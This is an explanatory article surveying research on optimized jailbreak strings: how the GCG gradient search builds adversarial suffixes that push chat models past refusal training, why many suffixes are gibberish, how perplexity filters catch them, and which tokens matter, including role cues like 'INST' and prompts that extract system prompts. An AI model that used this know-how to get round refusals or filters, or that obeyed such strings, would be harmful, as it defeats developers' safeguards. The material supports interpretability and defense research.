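# What the tokens of optimized jailbreak strings encode, from gibberish to fluent prompts

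## How attack strings are found and why many are unreadable

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as a chatbot usually give it extra training so that it declines certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or a weapon. An attack string is text, found by automated search, that makes such a model produce output its developers trained it to refuse. In the usual setup, the request stays in plain language, and a short attack string added at the end, called an adversarial suffix, determines whether the model answers. Many attack strings are jumbles of word fragments, stray brackets, foreign words and bits of code, while others read like ordinary English.

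A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other symbols. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. A chatbot produces its answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating.

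### From trigger words to jailbreaks

The search technique is older than chatbots that refuse requests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token sequences that push a model toward a chosen prediction on any input. For one target, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, they limited the sequence to three words and excluded obvious sentiment words, which would have been an easy solution. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those words to the start of positive reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

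Other triggers made more sense. Some models judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Adding the word "nobody" before the second sentence made one such model answer "contradicts" for 99.43% of the pairs where the correct answer was "follows". Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, where "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label. They did not have a similar explanation for their triggers against GPT-2, a text generator, and called those nonsensical.

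Searching for attack strings is difficult because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. But the model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how the probability of the desired output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Wallace and colleagues, building on an earlier method called HotFlip, used the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible token swap without trying them all.

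Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used much the same idea, but not for an attack. They wanted to find out what fill-in-the-blank models had learned, and small changes in the wording of hand-written questions altered the results. For judging film reviews, the best prompt their search found for a model called RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank. It reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a hand-written sentence about the movie. For the position a player has on a team, the search produced an ungrammatical row of tokens that included "striker", "baseman" and "defensive". Shin and colleagues conceded that their prompts lack interpretability, but these three tokens are related to the prompt's subject. Researchers have since extended the name autoprompt to machine-generated prompts in general.

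In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) then applied this kind of search to chat models with refusal training. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), produced most of the unreadable strings that later work examines.

### What the GCG search optimizes

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the system, user and assistant turns begin and end. The system turn holds standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot. The user controls only the text inside the user's turn. An adversarial suffix therefore sits between the user's request and the template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, where the answer begins.

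In refusal training, developers train the model further on selected examples until an apology becomes the likely continuation after a disallowed request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, give a typical apology: "I'm sorry, but as a large language model I can't do that".

GCG tries to make the model likely to open its reply by agreeing to the request. If the request is for a fake doctor's note, the target phrase would be something like "Sure, here is a fake doctor's note". Repeating the request in the target phrase ties the agreement to what the user asked for. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make that word more likely. Zou and colleagues could have targeted a complete forbidden answer, but many different answers would satisfy a request,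 and a suffix tuned to one exact text would fit only one request. GCG relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun.

Write *r* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *t* for the target phrase, which has *H* tokens. The template tokens stay the same throughout, so the notation leaves them out. GCG looks for the suffix that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid r, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

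The loss is the negative log-probability of the target phrase given the request and the suffix, so minimizing it makes the phrase as probable as possible. If the model gives the whole phrase a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7.

The search starts from a placeholder, such as a row of exclamation marks. For each position in the suffix, the program uses the gradient to pick tokens that might lower the loss. These picks are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. So the program runs the model on a sample of the swaps, keeps the suffix with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process from there. At each step, AutoPrompt tried replacements at only one position, picked in advance, whereas GCG compares swaps across all positions. To get a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and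 colleagues added up the loss over several of them.

The loss covers only the opening of the answer, so the model can produce that opening and still refuse. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, needed a separate category for failed attacks in which the model opened with "Sure" and then declined.

### Why the result is so often gibberish

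In the formula, the suffix is to the right of the bar, which means the formula conditions on it and scores only the target phrase. How probable the suffix is as text doesn't affect the score, so a swap that wrecks the grammar still improves the score if it makes the target phrase slightly more likely.

Readable strings are also very rare among the candidates. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defenses, still uses the standard formulation, in which a suffix is any sequence of *k* tokens from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token suffixes, and hardly any of them are English. A search with no preference for English is therefore unlikely to produce one that is.

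Garbled strings often make a target text more probable than natural text does, even when the target is harmless and although the model learned from natural text. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) has two examples from children's stories. In one, a boy wishes he had listened to his mom and hopes that someone would "help him." The real opening gave those last two words a loss of 11.55, while a garbled string found by GCG gave them a lower loss of 10.11. In the other example, the losses were 17.22 for the real text and 12.99 for the garbled string. These are only two cases, but *Talking Nonsense* (2024) compared gibberish and natural prompts on four datasets and four models, and the gibberish made the target text more probable for the LLaMA 2 models among them.

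The fixed length of an attack string also adds clutter. Whoever runs the search chooses the number of token slots beforehand, and every slot must hold a token, even one that contributes nothing to the result. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), which applies a variant of GCG to harmless text, suggests that some tokens in the final prompt are there only to fill a slot.

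To test whether the search could also produce readable text, Jain and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards ordinary wording, but the attacks stopped working as the weight on that term grew. Later methods do find fluent strings under such constraints, so the failure was a limit of the 2023 search.

This explains why attack strings can be gibberish, but not what the gibberish does. It also makes readable fragments in unconstrained strings more interesting, because the search doesn't require them. Such a fragment may have lowered the loss, or it may be left over in a position that didn't affect the loss, and we can't tell which by reading it.

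### Perplexity

The usual measure of how odd a text is for a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The GCG loss and perplexity are both calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens. The GCG loss uses the tokens of the target phrase, while a suffix's perplexity uses the tokens of the suffix itself. Here are two four-token strings with invented probabilities.

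| String | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| once / upon / a / time | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 3.5 |
| lamp / }} / ofive / Tuesday | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | about 31,600 |

For the first string, the natural logarithms sum to −5.04 and average −1.26, so the perplexity is *e* to the power 1.26, or about 3.5. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each step. "Once" was not especially likely, but it made the rest nearly certain. In the second string, no token helps to predict the next. The logarithms average −10.36, which gives a perplexity of about 31,600.

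Real GCG suffixes have perplexities between those two, but much closer to the higher one. *Mask-GCG* (2025) used GPT-2 to measure 600 suffixes across three models and found a median perplexity of 4,583.5 for ordinary GCG. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, reports that Alon and Kamfonas found perplexities above 1,000 for nearly 90% of GCG strings. Jain and colleagues built a filter that rejects prompts with a perplexity above the highest in a standard collection of harmful requests. On five models, at most 1% of prompts with a GCG suffix got through.

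The same filter also stopped, on average, 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, depending on the version. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a high score doesn't prove an attack. Unreadable attack strings usually have high perplexity, but readable text can have it too, because perplexity doesn't measure meaning. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of 136.60 and "This film is bad" has 237.38, while "This film is goodd", a typo any reader would understand, has 1,044.97.

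### Terms for what happens inside the model

Some of the evidence about attack strings comes from the model's internals. A model processes text in layers, computing lists of numbers called activations at each token position. Each position has a running list, the residual stream, and every layer makes two additions to it. One comes from a component that works on each position separately. The other comes from attention, which copies information from earlier positions, weighted by scores that the model computes. Ben-Tov and colleagues stress that only attention moves information between positions. A suffix can therefore affect the answer only through attention from later positions, either the closing template tokens or the answer itself.

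A list of numbers is a point in a space with many dimensions, and that space has directions. The projection of an activation *x* onto a direction *v* is their dot product divided by the length of *v*, and it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0). Researchers often find a direction by comparing activations on harmful prompts with activations on harmless ones. The refusal direction is one where the activation's projection predicts and controls whether the model refuses.

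To observe a signal like this, a researcher runs the model and records an attention score or a projection. To intervene on it, the researcher changes something and checks whether the output changes. For example, they might block the attention from the suffix to some later position, or copy activations from a successful attack into a failed one. Deleting a token from the input is also an intervention. Removing or replacing a part to see what depended on it is called ablation.

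Shin and colleagues warned in 2020 that attention scores may correlate with what a model knows without being caused by it. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports a related problem with attacks. When the optimized tokens were placed before the request instead of after it, the attacks worked even though attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request. Judging importance by attention in the later layers would have missed the tokens that made the attacks work.

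### Needed, meaningful, causal

Researchers ask three different questions about a token in an attack string. They test whether the output depends on it by deleting or replacing it. They find out what it means to a human reader by having someone read it. To learn what it causes inside the model, they examine the activations and preferably intervene on them. People easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. Mostly they assume that what a token means to a reader explains what it causes inside the model, because a recognizable word surrounded by gibberish looks like an explanation.

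A meaningful phrase in a prompt can seem to explain a model's output without affecting it. Rakotonirina and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B a natural English passage that ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued "of which would come from the Treasury." The word "Government" seems to explain the mention of the Treasury, but when they deleted "the Government for", the model produced the same continuation word for word.

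The 2026 paper *From Stories to Features* made suffixes with a faster variant of GCG and measured activations at the last special token before the answer. The suffixes look like noise, but they shifted activations along directions with plain-language labels. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was along a direction labeled as fulfilling a request written in cipher. The paper observed this shift but did not intervene on it, so it remains open whether the shift caused the compliance or only accompanied it.

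## Which tokens matter: deleting, replacing and shuffling them

A 20-token attack string could depend on all 20 of its tokens, or on only three, with the other 17 left over from the search. To find out, researchers delete a token, replace it or shuffle the token order, then run the model again to check whether the string still works.

### What each test can miss

Deleting a token tests whether the output depends on having a token in that position. But deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier and makes the tokens on either side of the gap adjacent, so a change in the output may come from the new arrangement rather than the missing token.

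Replacing a token avoids this because the string keeps its length, but the result depends on the replacement. "Irish" may have the same effect as "Ireland" where a bracket would not, so a researcher who tried only the bracket would wrongly conclude that no other token works in place of "Ireland".

Shuffling keeps all the tokens and changes only their order. If the shuffled string still produces the output, the string works like a loose collection of keywords. If it doesn't, order matters somewhere in the string, but the test can't show where. Order may matter only because tokenizers split many words into pieces, which shuffling separates.

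Testing one token at a time can also miss effects that depend on several tokens together. Here are three invented pairs and what happens when a researcher removes one token or both.

| Tokens left in the string | Two hints at the same subject, where one is enough | Two halves of a necessary word | An unnecessary pair of brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | works | works | works |
| Only the first | works | fails | fails |
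| Only the second | works | fails | fails |
| Neither | fails | fails | works |

Deleting either hint alone changes nothing, so both hints look useless, but the string fails if both are deleted. Deleting only one bracket breaks the string, so the brackets look as important as the halves of the word, but the string would still work with both deleted. Only deleting both tokens of a pair together would show this. Long strings have too many combinations to test them all. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, 20 have over a million, and 30 have over a billion.

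### Pruning jailbreak suffixes

*Mask-GCG* searched for unnecessary tokens in jailbreak suffixes, using 50 harmful requests and three chat models (Llama-2-Chat with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Vicuna-7B). It multiplied the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model by a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1 the token has its full effect, which shrinks to almost nothing as the weight nears 0.

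The program learned these weights during the search, with a penalty on the average weight. The penalty pulls every weight down, so a weight stays high only if lowering it would make the target phrase less likely. The program then deleted tokens whose weight fell below a threshold and restored them if the deletion increased the loss.

The program deleted very few tokens. The table gives the average share it deleted from suffixes made with ordinary GCG, with the percentages converted to token counts.

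| Model | 20-token suffixes | 30-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.8% (1.2 tokens) | 9.9% (3.0 tokens) |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.4% (0.3 tokens) | 2.1% (0.6 tokens) |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.2% (1.0 tokens) | 10.5% (3.2 tokens) |
| Average | 4.1% (0.8 tokens) | 7.5% (2.3 tokens) |

So a typical 20-token suffix lost about one token, and a typical 30-token suffix lost two or three. The largest reduction in the paper was 40%, for a suffix that shrank from 30 tokens to 18. For suffixes produced by two other methods, the average reductions were between 1.5% and 4.5%.

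The higher figure for 30 tokens may be partly an artifact of padding. The researchers filled out the 30-token suffixes with exclamation marks, and some of the deleted tokens may be exclamation marks that the search never replaced with anything useful.

In the paper, punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of", tended to get low weights, while words with more meaning got high ones. Removing the low-weight tokens didn't make the suffixes readable. Their median perplexity fell by 24%, to 3,486.4, which is still far above that of ordinary text.

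Pruning seemed to have little effect on the attacks' success rate. At 20 tokens, the average was 77% with and without it, and at 30 tokens it was 78% with pruning and 81% without. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss, because it used 50 requests, each worth two percentage points, and individual models' results changed in both directions. With pruning at 20 tokens, success rose from 58% to 68% on Llama-2-7B and fell from 74% to 66% on Llama-2-13B.

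The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrases from a list of typical refusals. An off-topic or nonsensical answer passes this check, so the success rate would not have shown it if deleting a token had turned a full answer into a useless one.

These numbers are also an unreliable count of the tokens that matter, because the pruning happened while the search was still running, so the remaining tokens could change to make up for a deleted one. The experiment shows that GCG can work with slightly fewer slots, but not what deleting the same tokens from a finished suffix would do.

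### Pruning harmless autoprompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran all three tests on finished strings, but with harmless text. Their main model was Pythia-6.9B, a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to act as a chatbot. They let it continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token autoprompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They dropped passages where the model's continuation resembled the real article, since the model might have memorized those. This left 208 cases, each with a passage, an autoprompt and the continuation that both produce. The continuations averaged 8.4 tokens.

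To prune an autoprompt, the researchers tried deleting each of its ten tokens in turn and kept a nine-token version that still gave the identical continuation. They repeated this with the shorter string until every further deletion changed the output. If two tokens hint at the same subject, the procedure can remove one but then keeps the other, which has become necessary. It can't remove an unnecessary pair of brackets, because deleting either bracket alone changes the output. When several deletions worked equally well, the researchers picked one at random, so a second run might have kept different tokens.

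Of the autoprompts, 73.2% could be shortened, and these lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. Across all the autoprompts, the average loss was 1.9 tokens, or slightly less than one in five.

Strange-looking tokens were deleted more often than others. Digits, punctuation, pieces of code and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the tokens that stayed. Nouns, verbs and adjectives were especially likely to stay. But most tokens stayed, so these percentages also imply that a little over two thirds of the strange-looking tokens were needed. Much of what makes an autoprompt look like gibberish therefore contributes to the prompt's effect.

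### An example with a painting

One of the shortened autoprompts is "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides". Pythia continues it with "to sell it to pay off her debts."

This prompt is less mysterious than most autoprompts because it contains most of the story, even though it isn't a sentence. Its last word, "decides", leads grammatically into "to sell". Presumably, Anne sells the painting because of her creditors.

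Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced single tokens. Changing "creditors" to a pair of parentheses made the continuation "to take a break from her work and go for a walk." This removed the debts, as one would expect, but also the sale.

When "Im" replaced "Anne", the model continued "to sell it to a wealthy collector." The continuation still mentioned a sale but no longer mentioned debts, even though "creditors" remained in the prompt. The debts depended on both words in this example, so it would be misleading to say "creditors" alone encodes them. Each of these results also comes from a single substitute, so another woman's name might have worked as well as "Anne".

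### Keyword tokens and filler tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each token in the shortened autoprompts with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, to avoid relying on one substitute. For each original token, they recorded which substitutes left the continuation exactly the same.

At least one substitute worked for 76.4% of the tokens. The average number of working substitutes per token was 302.8, but the median was only 15, so a minority of very replaceable tokens pulled the average up. The median was 9 for tokens that look like language and 73.5 for digits, punctuation and similar tokens.

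A keyword token is one that only a few other tokens can replace. Its substitutes are usually related to it in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Often the relation is looser: "then" could replace "before", and "meeting" or "leaving" could replace "forming".

A filler token is one that the researchers couldn't delete but could replace with many unrelated tokens. The most frequent substitutes for filler tokens were word fragments, numbers and common names such as Moore, Brown and Smith.

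Both kinds of swap occur in one autoprompt about birds, which contains the words "Several", "feather" and "collectively". The model continues it with ", as if they were a single bird." Replacing "Several" with "Accordingly" did not change this continuation, but replacing "feather" with "bands" changed its last word from "bird" to "band".

Oddly, a filler can be replaced with almost anything but can't be deleted. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that where digits are interchangeable, the model may need some quantity or date, but not a particular one. The same could be true of surnames. Alternatively, a filler might keep its neighbors apart or at a certain distance from the end of the prompt, but their experiments didn't test this.

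Keywords and fillers are best understood as the ends of a scale. Rakotonirina and colleagues used 50 substitutes as the cutoff when they colored their examples, but a token with 45 substitutes hardly differs from one with 55. By their cutoff, 34% of the language-like tokens and 55% of the others had large sets of substitutes.

The swap from "feather" to "bands" suggests that a token can contribute its own meaning to the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested this across the roughly 3% of cases where a replacement changed exactly one word of the continuation. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token, so the tendency is real but weak.

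The four researchers also tested whether people can tell which tokens are important by labeling the tokens themselves, looking at each autoprompt together with its continuation. Tokens they labeled important had a median of 2 substitutes. For the rest, the paper gives a median of 15 in one place and 35 in another. The figure of 35 fits better, because 15 is the median for all tokens.

So people can partly read autoprompts, but only when they can also see the continuation. Once a reader knows that the continuation mentions debts, "creditors" is easy to spot. The labels don't show that anyone could predict the continuation from the autoprompt alone. On 50 tokens that all four labelers labeled, they were unanimous for 63.3%.

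### The last token and the order of the rest

The last token of an autoprompt stood out in both tests because the researchers could almost never delete or replace it without wrecking the continuation.

The likely reason is that the last token comes immediately before the output and has to fit with its first word, while the search can put nearly anything in the middle of the string. Most pairs of neighboring tokens in the autoprompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common there as pairs in natural text. A typical example is "decides" followed by "to".

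This suggested to Rakotonirina and colleagues that the tokens before the last one might be a loose collection of keywords. To test this, they shuffled the tokens and compared the resulting continuations with the originals using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. The average BLEU was 0.03 when they shuffled all the tokens and 0.06 when they kept the last token in place and shuffled the rest.

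The difference is statistically reliable, but both scores are close to zero. The order of the earlier tokens matters a great deal, so the idea was wrong. Order probably matters partly because some short sequences belong together. Among the pairs of neighboring autoprompt tokens that occur in the Pile, 60.5% are more common there in the autoprompt's order than in reverse.

### The same tests on natural text

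Like autoprompts, ordinary text can lose many tokens without changing the model's output. Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the tests on the original Wikipedia passages, which averaged 39 tokens, and could shorten more than 99.5% of them. They removed an average of 23.8 tokens, or 61% of the passage, and the model still produced the same continuation word for word.

The procedure also removed tokens from the last ten in 95% of the passages, so it didn't only trim the distant beginning. One passage mentioned an autoimmune reaction "causing the body's immune cells to", which the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues." Many pruned passages were no longer grammatical and read like telegrams or lists of words. The last token was again the most important, and the passages also contained keywords and fillers.

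This makes the gibberish less surprising. A language model can often fluently continue a broken list of words, even when the list started out as good English. Autoprompts may work partly because the search finds such lists directly.

After pruning, a natural passage still had about 15 tokens, while an autoprompt that produced the same continuation had about eight. This makes sense because the search chose the autoprompt's tokens for that one continuation, while the writer of the Wikipedia article had other purposes.

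### An apparent contradiction

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the claim that autoprompts contain unnecessary tokens. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) collected the model's answers to ordinary instructions such as "Describe the star formation process", then used GCG to find garbled prompts that made the same answers likely. They also suspected that only a few of the tokens affected the model's answers.

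To test this, they replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with [UNK], a special symbol for text that a tokenizer doesn't recognize. They did this for both the garbled prompts and the original instructions. The replacements generally changed the model's behavior more in the garbled prompts. For the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 models, hardly any token in the garbled prompts could be replaced without effect. They concluded that optimized prompts, unlike natural ones, depend on all of their tokens.

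The two papers agree that autoprompts are more fragile than natural text. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of a natural passage but only about 19% of an autoprompt. The papers disagree about whether autoprompts contain tokens that don't matter, but differences in method could account for most of this disagreement.

One difference is the choice of replacement. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that an average of 302.8 out of 10,000 substitutes (about 3%) left the output unchanged. If they had tried only one random substitute for each token, they would have seen the output change about 97% of the time and might have concluded that every token was essential. A researcher who uses only [UNK] runs much the same risk. [UNK] may even be worse than a random word, because modern tokenizers can split almost any text into known pieces and seldom need such a symbol, so the model may have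 had little training on it. The test then measures the effect of removing the old token combined with the effect of inserting the new one.

The other difference is how the two papers decided whether the output had changed. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at the single continuation the model produces when it always picks the most likely token. For the [UNK] experiment, Melamed and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of many possible outputs. For a prompt *p* and a changed prompt *p′*, they estimated it as

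$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p) - \log P(d_i \mid p')\big]$$

where *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>n</sub> are outputs that the model produced from *p*. The divergence is zero if the change makes no difference to any output's probability. At a value of 2, the outputs have become about 7.4 times less likely on average, because 7.4 is *e* squared.

Here are two invented cases in which the model has only two possible outputs, A and B.

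| Probabilities with the full prompt | Probabilities after the change | Most likely output | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.90, B 0.10 | A 0.60, B 0.40 | still A | 0.23 |
| A 0.51, B 0.49 | A 0.49, B 0.51 | now B | 0.0008 |

When the probability of A drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the KL divergence shows a clear effect, but A is still the model's first choice, so a researcher who checks only the output would say that the token didn't matter. When it drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the output changes even though the probabilities have barely moved. A token can therefore be dispensable by one measure and important by the other without either measurement being wrong.

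Rules based on matching words can also give odd results. In one of the Pythia examples, a replacement changed "in a suicide bombing in Iraq" to "in Iraq". The BLEU score was 0.03, which put this change in the same category as one that turned the sale of a painting into a walk.

The loss check in *Mask-GCG* is closer to the KL divergence in this respect. It keeps any token that makes the target phrase even slightly more probable, even if the attack would have succeeded without it. This may be one reason *Mask-GCG* removed so few tokens.

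The choice of measure also affects the results for word order. Both papers report results for shuffled prompts on Pythia-6.9B. The BLEU scores for shuffled autoprompts (0.03) and shuffled natural passages (0.02) are almost equally low. Using KL divergence, Melamed and colleagues found that shuffling disturbed the natural prompt more in practically all of their 100 pairs. BLEU can't show such a difference when both scores are near zero. For Mistral, however, shuffling disturbed the garbled prompts more, and for Vicuna there was no clear difference.

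In a later experiment, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*) measured the KL divergence after deleting single tokens, instead of replacing them with [UNK], in optimized prompts for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. In each prompt, one token had an outsized effect and most of the others had very little. This is much closer to what Rakotonirina and colleagues found, even though all three researchers also worked on the [UNK] experiment and used the same kind of measure there. It suggests that [UNK] caused much of the contradiction, although the models and prompts also differed. Because this test removes only one token at a time, some of the tokens with little effect could still be backups for each other.

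### Do the results apply to chat models?

Most of this evidence comes from base models and harmless text, while jailbreaks target chat models. Rakotonirina and colleagues included one instruction-trained model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, and its results look different. The table's figures for tokens lost are averages over all prompts, including those that lost none.

| Model | Autoprompts they could shorten | Tokens lost, out of 10 | Share of natural text lost |
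|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 1.2 | 57% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73% | 1.9 | 61% |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 2.9 | 63% |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 1.2 | 61% |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 1.2 | 62% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 0.4 | 54% |

The researchers could shorten only 27% of the autoprompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, compared with 60% for OLMo-7B, the base model of the same size. The instruction-trained model still tolerated the loss of 54% of a natural passage, so the change is mostly in the autoprompts rather than in a general sensitivity to missing words. Perhaps instruction training makes it harder to force a particular continuation, so the search needs nearly every token. But this result comes from only 104 autoprompts for one model, which isn't enough to establish a rule.

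Other results from chat models support this. The average loss of 0.4 tokens out of ten is 4%, about the same as the 4.1% that *Mask-GCG* deleted from 20-token jailbreak suffixes, though the close match is partly luck because the two experiments used different tests. In *Talking Nonsense*, which used Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, removing a single token cut the success rate of gibberish prompts to below 20%. The finding that one token in five is unnecessary comes from base models and shouldn't be applied to jailbreak suffixes, because the evidence from chat models suggests a much smaller share.

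It's also unclear how many of the necessary tokens in a jailbreak suffix are keywords and how many are fillers. *Mask-GCG* learned weights and deleted tokens, but it didn't try thousands of substitutes in each position, which is how Rakotonirina and colleagues told the two apart.

The importance of the last token is even less certain to carry over to chat models. In a base model, the last token of the prompt seems to matter so much because it comes right before the output. In a chat model, template tokens separate the suffix from the output, so the suffix's last token doesn't have to lead into "Sure".

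The OLMo-7B-Instruct results don't settle this. Keeping the last token in place while shuffling the rest still helped slightly, raising average BLEU from 0.01 to 0.02. But the researchers mention no chat template, and the model's task was to continue Wikipedia text, so the output probably came directly after the prompt, as in a base model.

In the 2025 experiment by Melamed and colleagues, the most influential token for base models was most often a punctuation mark, typically at the end of the prompt. One example comes from a small model they had trained on children's stories. The optimized prompt was a row of mostly unrelated words from "Bee" to "dancers", followed by a period. Deleting the period gave a KL divergence of 16.23, which means the original outputs became about 11 million times less likely. Deleting "Bee" gave 2.75, and "dancers" 0.74.

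The period probably matters so much because it ends the previous sentence, and the outputs start with a new one. The result was similar for the ordinary English version of the prompt, with 14.80 for its final period.

In the instruction-trained models, by contrast, the most influential token was most often a noun. This may be because a chat template already marks the end of the message, making the final punctuation less influential. Instruction training itself could also have caused the shift, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

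Two studies of actual jailbreaks help show which tokens matter, though neither tests single tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues took successful GCG attacks on Gemma 2, a small chat model from Google, and blocked attention from the whole suffix to the template tokens before the answer. Nearly all the attacks failed. When they instead blocked attention from the suffix to the opening words of the answer, only some failed. This suggests that the suffix acts mainly through the template tokens, and any suffix token could contribute to that, whatever its position.

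Eddoubi and colleagues put the optimized tokens before the request, so the last of them was far from the answer. These attacks succeeded for 35% of the requests on Llama-2-7B, compared with 40% for ordinary suffixes, and for 60% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45%. This suggests that jailbreaks, unlike the autoprompts for Pythia, don't need a last optimized token that leads into the answer.

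## Readable fragments: code, foreign words, role cues and commands

Mostly unreadable attack strings often contain readable fragments, such as a programming command, a German word, a first name or an order like "respond Yes". *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) catalogs these fragments and proposes an explanation for each kind.

The researchers used GCG and slight variants, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Most of their goals were not jailbreaks. Some strings made the model recite a fixed row of digits, swear, repeat its system prompt or end its reply at once. Others made a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund that its instructions prohibited. The researchers then read the strings and grouped the fragments they recognized.

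| Kind of fragment | Isolated examples | Proposed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code | "RewriteRule", "newcommand", brackets | The model completes a program instead of having a conversation |
| Foreign words | "erste" (German for "first") | The model moves away from the language of its refusal training |
| Role cues | "INST", brackets left open | The model loses track of who is speaking |
| Calls to action | "write repeatedly" | The model follows the command |
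| Named people | "Caroline asks" | The model defers to the person |
| Glitch tokens | "Mediabestanden", "Webachiv" | A token that was rare in training makes the model behave erratically |

### Code and foreign words

Geiping and colleagues consider code the broadest mechanism in their strings. Refusal training teaches a model how to behave in a conversation, but programs follow different rules. A program that defines a command and then runs it prints whatever the definition contains, even a swear word. A model responding as if it were completing a program might therefore do the same.

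They also searched for strings that make the model refuse, no matter what text comes before them. Some readable fragments in these strings do seem to reflect the target, such as "dangerous", "murder" and "guns". But all seven examples also contain brackets, and several contain code terms such as "clojure" (a programming language) and "tikz" (a drawing package). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that code helps a model escape its refusal training. Code may have a more general effect, such as separating the string from the text before it, or the search may favor these tokens whatever the target is.

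The explanation for foreign words builds on earlier findings that models refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. But the foreign words in these strings come mostly from German, Russian and Chinese, which have plenty of training data. A few German words also don't change the language of a mostly English prompt.

Sometimes a foreign word's meaning seems more relevant than its language. Strings that make the model repeat its system prompt often contain "first", and the German "erste" also appears in such strings. The system prompt is the first text in the conversation, so "erste" may simply have the same effect as "first".

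### Role cues

A role cue is a fragment that suggests another speaker's turn has begun. Geiping and colleagues call the use of such fragments "role hacking" and describe two forms of it.

Some readable fragments are pieces of turn markers. Llama 2's chat template puts markers containing "INST" around each user message, and "INST" was among the most frequent tokens in the attack strings. Inside a suffix, it might lead the model to treat the user's turn as over and the text that follows as part of the answer.

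This explanation can only apply to models whose template uses "INST". *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) points out that different model families mark the same role with entirely different tokens. Vicuna is a useful comparison because it shares Llama 2's tokenizer (Lin, Brown and colleagues, *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024) but its template marks turns differently. A search on Vicuna can pick "INST", but should do so less often if the explanation is right. Among Geiping and colleagues' strings for extracting system prompts, the one for Llama-2-13B contains "INST" and the one for Vicuna-13B doesn't. One string per model is weak evidence, but the same comparison on a few hundred strings would be a good test.

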